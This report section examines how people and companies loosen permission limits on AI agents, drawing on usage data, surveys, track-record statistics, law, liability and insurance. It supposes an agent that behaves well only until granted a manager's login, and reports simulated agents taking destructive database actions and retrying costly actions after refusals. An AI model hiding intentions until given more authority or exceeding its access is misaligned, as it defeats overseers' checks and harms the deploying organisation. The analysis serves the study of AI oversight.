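The most detailed evidence about how people loosen limits comes from coding agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analysed millions of interactions with Claude Code and with the public API, through which other companies' software uses Claude. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

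Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often than new users, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.) Anthropic infers that as people gain experience, they move from approving each action to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

Both trends have other possible explanations. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so some users may have disliked the setting from the start and only later changed it. Users who distrusted the agent may have stopped using it before reaching 750 sessions. The interruptions are also weak evidence of vigilance. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of cases), and in another 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Even experienced users left more than 90% of turns uninterrupted, according to The Decoder's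 *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

The longest Claude Code turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, although a typical turn still lasted about 45 seconds. The growth was steady across model releases, so better models probably don't explain all of it. Anthropic believes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

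Most agent actions in a sample of 998,481 tool calls on the public API carried little risk. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, and 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions. At that rate, a company that required approval only for irreversible actions would interrupt its agents about once every 125 calls, which people could probably tolerate. But 0.8% of the sample is still about 8,000 calls. Claude classified the calls and could not distinguish real actions from tests. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where programmers can undo many changes, so the irreversible share may rise as agents spread to other work.

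People also supervised simple tasks more closely than complex ones. They were involved in some way in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. A complex task has more steps, so approving every step takes longer.

By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that let it run some shell commands (instructions to the computer's operating system) without asking for approval. Anthropic reports that this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. It says 5% allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python. The second kind of rule is almost as broad as the first, because a Python program can do nearly anything its user can.

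62% of users had at some point bypassed permission prompts altogether or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions started with prompts off. The 62% includes people who did it only once, so the 25% is a better guide to everyday practice. A "don't ask again" rule also tends to stay in place after the user no longer needs it. Someone who allows Python on Monday to finish one job has also allowed it on Friday, because they have no particular reason to delete the rule.

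A strict limit can protect people less than a milder one if it annoys them so much that they switch it off. Gusto, a payroll software company, adopted Claude Code's milder auto mode because constant prompts were pushing its engineers to bypass permission checks entirely. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), recent versions start in auto mode on every plan.

### What companies report

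*AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, October 2026) describes a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Of these, 70% said their organisations let AI take decisions and actions that would have needed a person's approval a year earlier, but only 49% could see and audit every action an agent took. The survey came from Illumio, which sells tools for restricting access within networks and so had a commercial interest in finding this gap.

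*Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that 69% of respondents said limiting what AI can access matters more than predicting every threat, but only 25% named a defined list of permitted actions as one of their two main controls. Raghu Nandakumara, an Illumio vice president, told Zorz that companies don't want to disrupt the workflow that made an agent useful, so they plan to restrict it once they understand it better, but rarely do.

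The survey also found that 26% were comfortable letting AI grant or revoke access permissions without supervision, which could allow an agent to raise its own limits.

Other surveys suggest more caution. *Companies want autonomous IT operations but hesitate to let AI act alone* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 90% of companies wanted to move towards autonomous IT operations within two years, but 77% hesitated to let AI make an operational decision without human approval. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, 53% of organisations let agents act alone on low-risk tasks but reviewed riskier ones, and only 13% ran fully autonomous agents. These results are compatible with Illumio's 70%, because a company can let agents make some routine decisions and keep the rest for people.

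Managers may also be wrong about how much access their agents have. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) describes a survey of 202 IT and security leaders conducted for Cequence, another security vendor. Of those leaders, 94% were confident their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% had done the work to make sure.

### How much a clean record proves

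Companies may also be giving agents more authority because the agents have earned it, as they do with employees after a good year. Whether an agent's track record justifies a looser limit depends on how long the record is and how much the company could lose.

Suppose each action has the same small probability q of causing a disaster, independently of the others. The chance of n actions without a disaster is (1 − q)ⁿ. If that chance is below 5%, a clean record is good evidence that the true rate is lower than q. This gives a simple rule, that n clean actions show with 95% confidence that

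q < 3/n, approximately.

A company could use this to decide when to drop an approval prompt. In the earlier example, each prompt cost $0.42 of a programmer's time. If the reviewer would catch every harmful action, dropping the prompt saves money only when q × L is below $0.42, where L is the cost of one harmful action. The company therefore needs a record of about 3L/0.42 actions with no harmful ones. The table assumes the agent takes 200 such actions per working day.

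| Cost of one harmful action | Highest acceptable rate | Clean actions needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 1 in 1,200 | 3,600 | 18 working days |
| $50,000 | 1 in 120,000 | 360,000 | 7 years |
| $5 million | 1 in 12 million | 36 million | 720 years |

A good record is a good reason to stop reviewing an agent's actions when the possible losses are small and recoverable. A month without trouble is enough for actions that could cost $500, but no company could collect enough evidence from its own agent for actions that could cause a $5 million disaster. Less evidence is needed to drop a reviewer who misses most harmful actions. If the reviewer catches only 13.6% of them, as Anthropic's testers did, the company needs about 49,000 clean actions, or one year, to stop reviewing actions that could cost $50,000.

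Real records are weaker evidence than this, because the calculation assumes that the company notices every harmful action and that the agent stays the same. If the company notices only half of the harmful actions, it needs twice as many clean actions to support the same conclusion. If the manufacturer switched to a new model every three months, each model would complete about 12,500 actions, enough to show only that its rate of harmful actions was below about 1 in 4,200.

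A developer could quickly reach 36 million actions by pooling the records of thousands of customers. But the pooled record would be an average, and Xu and colleagues argue that the same model can be harmless in a test environment and catastrophic in a financial one. They conclude that records are comparable only when agents have a defined role with bounded permissions. A tight limit therefore makes an agent's record more informative. Widening the limit allows new kinds of action, for which the company has no record.

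Blocked attempts provide evidence sooner than disasters do. If an agent tries to exceed its access in one task out of 200, the company will probably see an attempt within 600 tasks, and the limit will have prevented any harm. A company considering a looser limit should look at how often the agent hit the current one and why.

### When behaviour changes with the stakes

A clean record cannot rule out an agent that is waiting for more authority. Suppose the manufacturer thinks there is an 80% chance that its agent is reliable, a 10% chance that it is careless and causes harm in one action out of 100, and a 10% chance that it will behave well only until it gets the manager's login. After 500 clean actions, the manufacturer can almost rule out carelessness, because a careless agent would have less than a 1% chance of such a record. The probability that the agent is reliable rises to 89%, but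 the probability that it is waiting for the login also rises, to 11%.

Another 500,000 clean actions would hardly change these figures, because the reliable agent and the waiting one would produce the same record. The 10% is an assumption, and the true figure for current models may be far lower, but good conduct under the old limit can't show that it is.

An agent's behaviour could change even without a hidden plan, because the login would expose it to new tasks it might handle badly and to more determined fraudsters. The manufacturer could raise the agent's limit in steps, from $5,000 to $10,000 and then $20,000, and start a new track record at each step. This would reveal problems that appear at modest stakes while the losses were still bearable. But an agent that waited to misbehave until $500,000 was at stake would pass every earlier step.

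### Laws on human oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to override the system's output or stop it, and to remain aware of their tendency to rely on it too much. The law does not require a person to approve every action. The oversight requirement applies only to certain uses, such as hiring and law enforcement, so it would normally cover an agent that ranked job applicants but not one that ordered bearings.

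The EU AI Act's duty of human oversight also has little force yet. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that a new regulation delayed the rules for standalone high-risk systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, without changing the duty itself. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) gives 2028 as the year the whole law takes effect. The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the delay only gave Brussels more time and did not fix what Raposo sees as the law's excessive demands on high-risk systems.

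Singapore's governance framework for agentic AI, published in January 2026, advises organisations to restrict an agent's tools and access before deployment and to decide which actions need a person's approval. The framework is voluntary, so it helps companies that already want to limit their agents more than it restrains those that don't.

Anthropic's February study advised governments against requiring people to approve every action an agent takes, because it said this would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company sells agents and gains from fewer approval prompts, but its later experiment with testers supports the point. A requirement to keep a complete record of agents' actions might be more useful, though about half of organisations could not meet it today, according to Illumio's figures.

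### Who pays for the damage

Liability discourages loose limits by making a company pay for harm to others. If the manufacturer had to compensate its suppliers and customers in full, it would count the whole $500,000 and again tolerate a p of only 7% instead of 14%. Nandakumara, a security executive, told Zorz that regulators and courts have consistently held the organisation that deployed an agent responsible for what it does, though the law remains less settled for payments by agents. He also said that financial regulators in Britain and Australia expect companies to name a person accountable for the results of AI.

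Personal responsibility may change behaviour more than a risk to the company's profits does. *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a survey of 600 security chiefs by the security company Trellix, in which respondents worried about their own liability. But while a security chief who will be blamed for an incident may want tight limits on agents, a sales director with a quarterly target may want loose ones. Nandakumara recommends holding the business leader who approved an agent responsible for the outcome, which would give the same person both the gains and the blame.

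Liability also gives a company no further reason to be careful once the potential damage exceeds what it can pay. A company with $300,000 in the bank loses the same amount whether its agent does $500,000 of damage or $5 million.

### Insurance priced by the action

Insurance can turn a rare loss into a regular cost. The manufacturer would then see the price of broad access every month, next to the savings. Xu and colleagues propose a premium of the form

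premium = (1 + θ)E + λT,

where E is the average loss, T is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, and θ and λ determine how much the insurer adds for its costs and for the risk of a very bad outcome.

Suppose θ is 20% and λ is 5%. For an agent that has the manager's login and misbehaves in 1% of months, E is $5,000 and T is $100,000, so the premium is $11,000 a month. The login brings in an extra $32,000 in a good month, so the manufacturer would buy the insurance and grant the access. If the agent misbehaves in 7% of months, the premium is $67,000 and the manufacturer would refuse. With narrow access, the premiums would be $110 and $670 respectively.

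The insurer still has to find out whether p is 1% or 7%, and no claims histories for AI agents exist yet. Xu and colleagues tested their method on simulated customers. Pricing each task by what the agent did and what the customer stood to lose reduced the average error from $17,700 to $569. They generated the losses with their own rules, so the result shows the advantage of pricing by task but not that the prices would be right. On 5,000 recorded coding runs, their risk score ranked a failed run above a successful one 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

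Agents are also harder to insure when many customers use the same model. Insurers can usually rely on most customers having no accident in a given year. But if a faulty update makes 1,000 customers' agents fail on the same day, the insurer has to pay all of them, and signing up more customers doesn't help. Xu and colleagues expect that policies would need limits or exclusions for such events, or government support.

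*Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) applies the same idea to single actions. Software compares each action with a safe alternative, such as drafting a large refund for a person to approve instead of paying it. It then calculates how much money to hold in reserve against the difference. If enough reserve remains, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the software substitutes the safe alternative or calls in a person. This resembles a budget for irreversible actions, but Chen also measures how much authority an agent gets for each amount of reserve.

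In a simulation of customer refunds, a fixed cap allowed the agent about 75% of the authority it could have used, with an average loss of $287. Pricing each action allowed 77% with an average loss of $147. The simulation had only five scenarios, and Chen chose the losses, so the size of the improvement may not carry over to a real company.

Chen's database test illustrates a risk of loosening a limit gradually. It replayed 360 sequences of actions that models had proposed. With a reserve of 6,250 units, no agent carried out a destructive action, and the average loss was $227. At 6,500 units, 4% more, agents had enough units to delete a table, and they took destructive actions in 53% of runs. The average loss rose to $947, about the same as with no limit. A manager who had raised the budget several times without trouble would have had no warning of this jump.

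Chen also ran three models live on two database tasks. A low reserve prevented all the losses, but the models differed in how many further costly actions they proposed after a refusal. An insurer could charge more for an agent that keeps trying, but five runs of each setting were too few to base a price on.

Neither paper describes insurance that a company can buy today, and Xu and colleagues note that existing cyber policies mainly cover breaches, outages and professional errors. Without an insurer, the manufacturer could still charge its purchasing department an internal premium for each agent's access and put the money in a reserve for losses. A manager who wanted the login would then have to find $11,000 a month in the department's budget, and would have a reason to give up the access when the agent no longer needed it.
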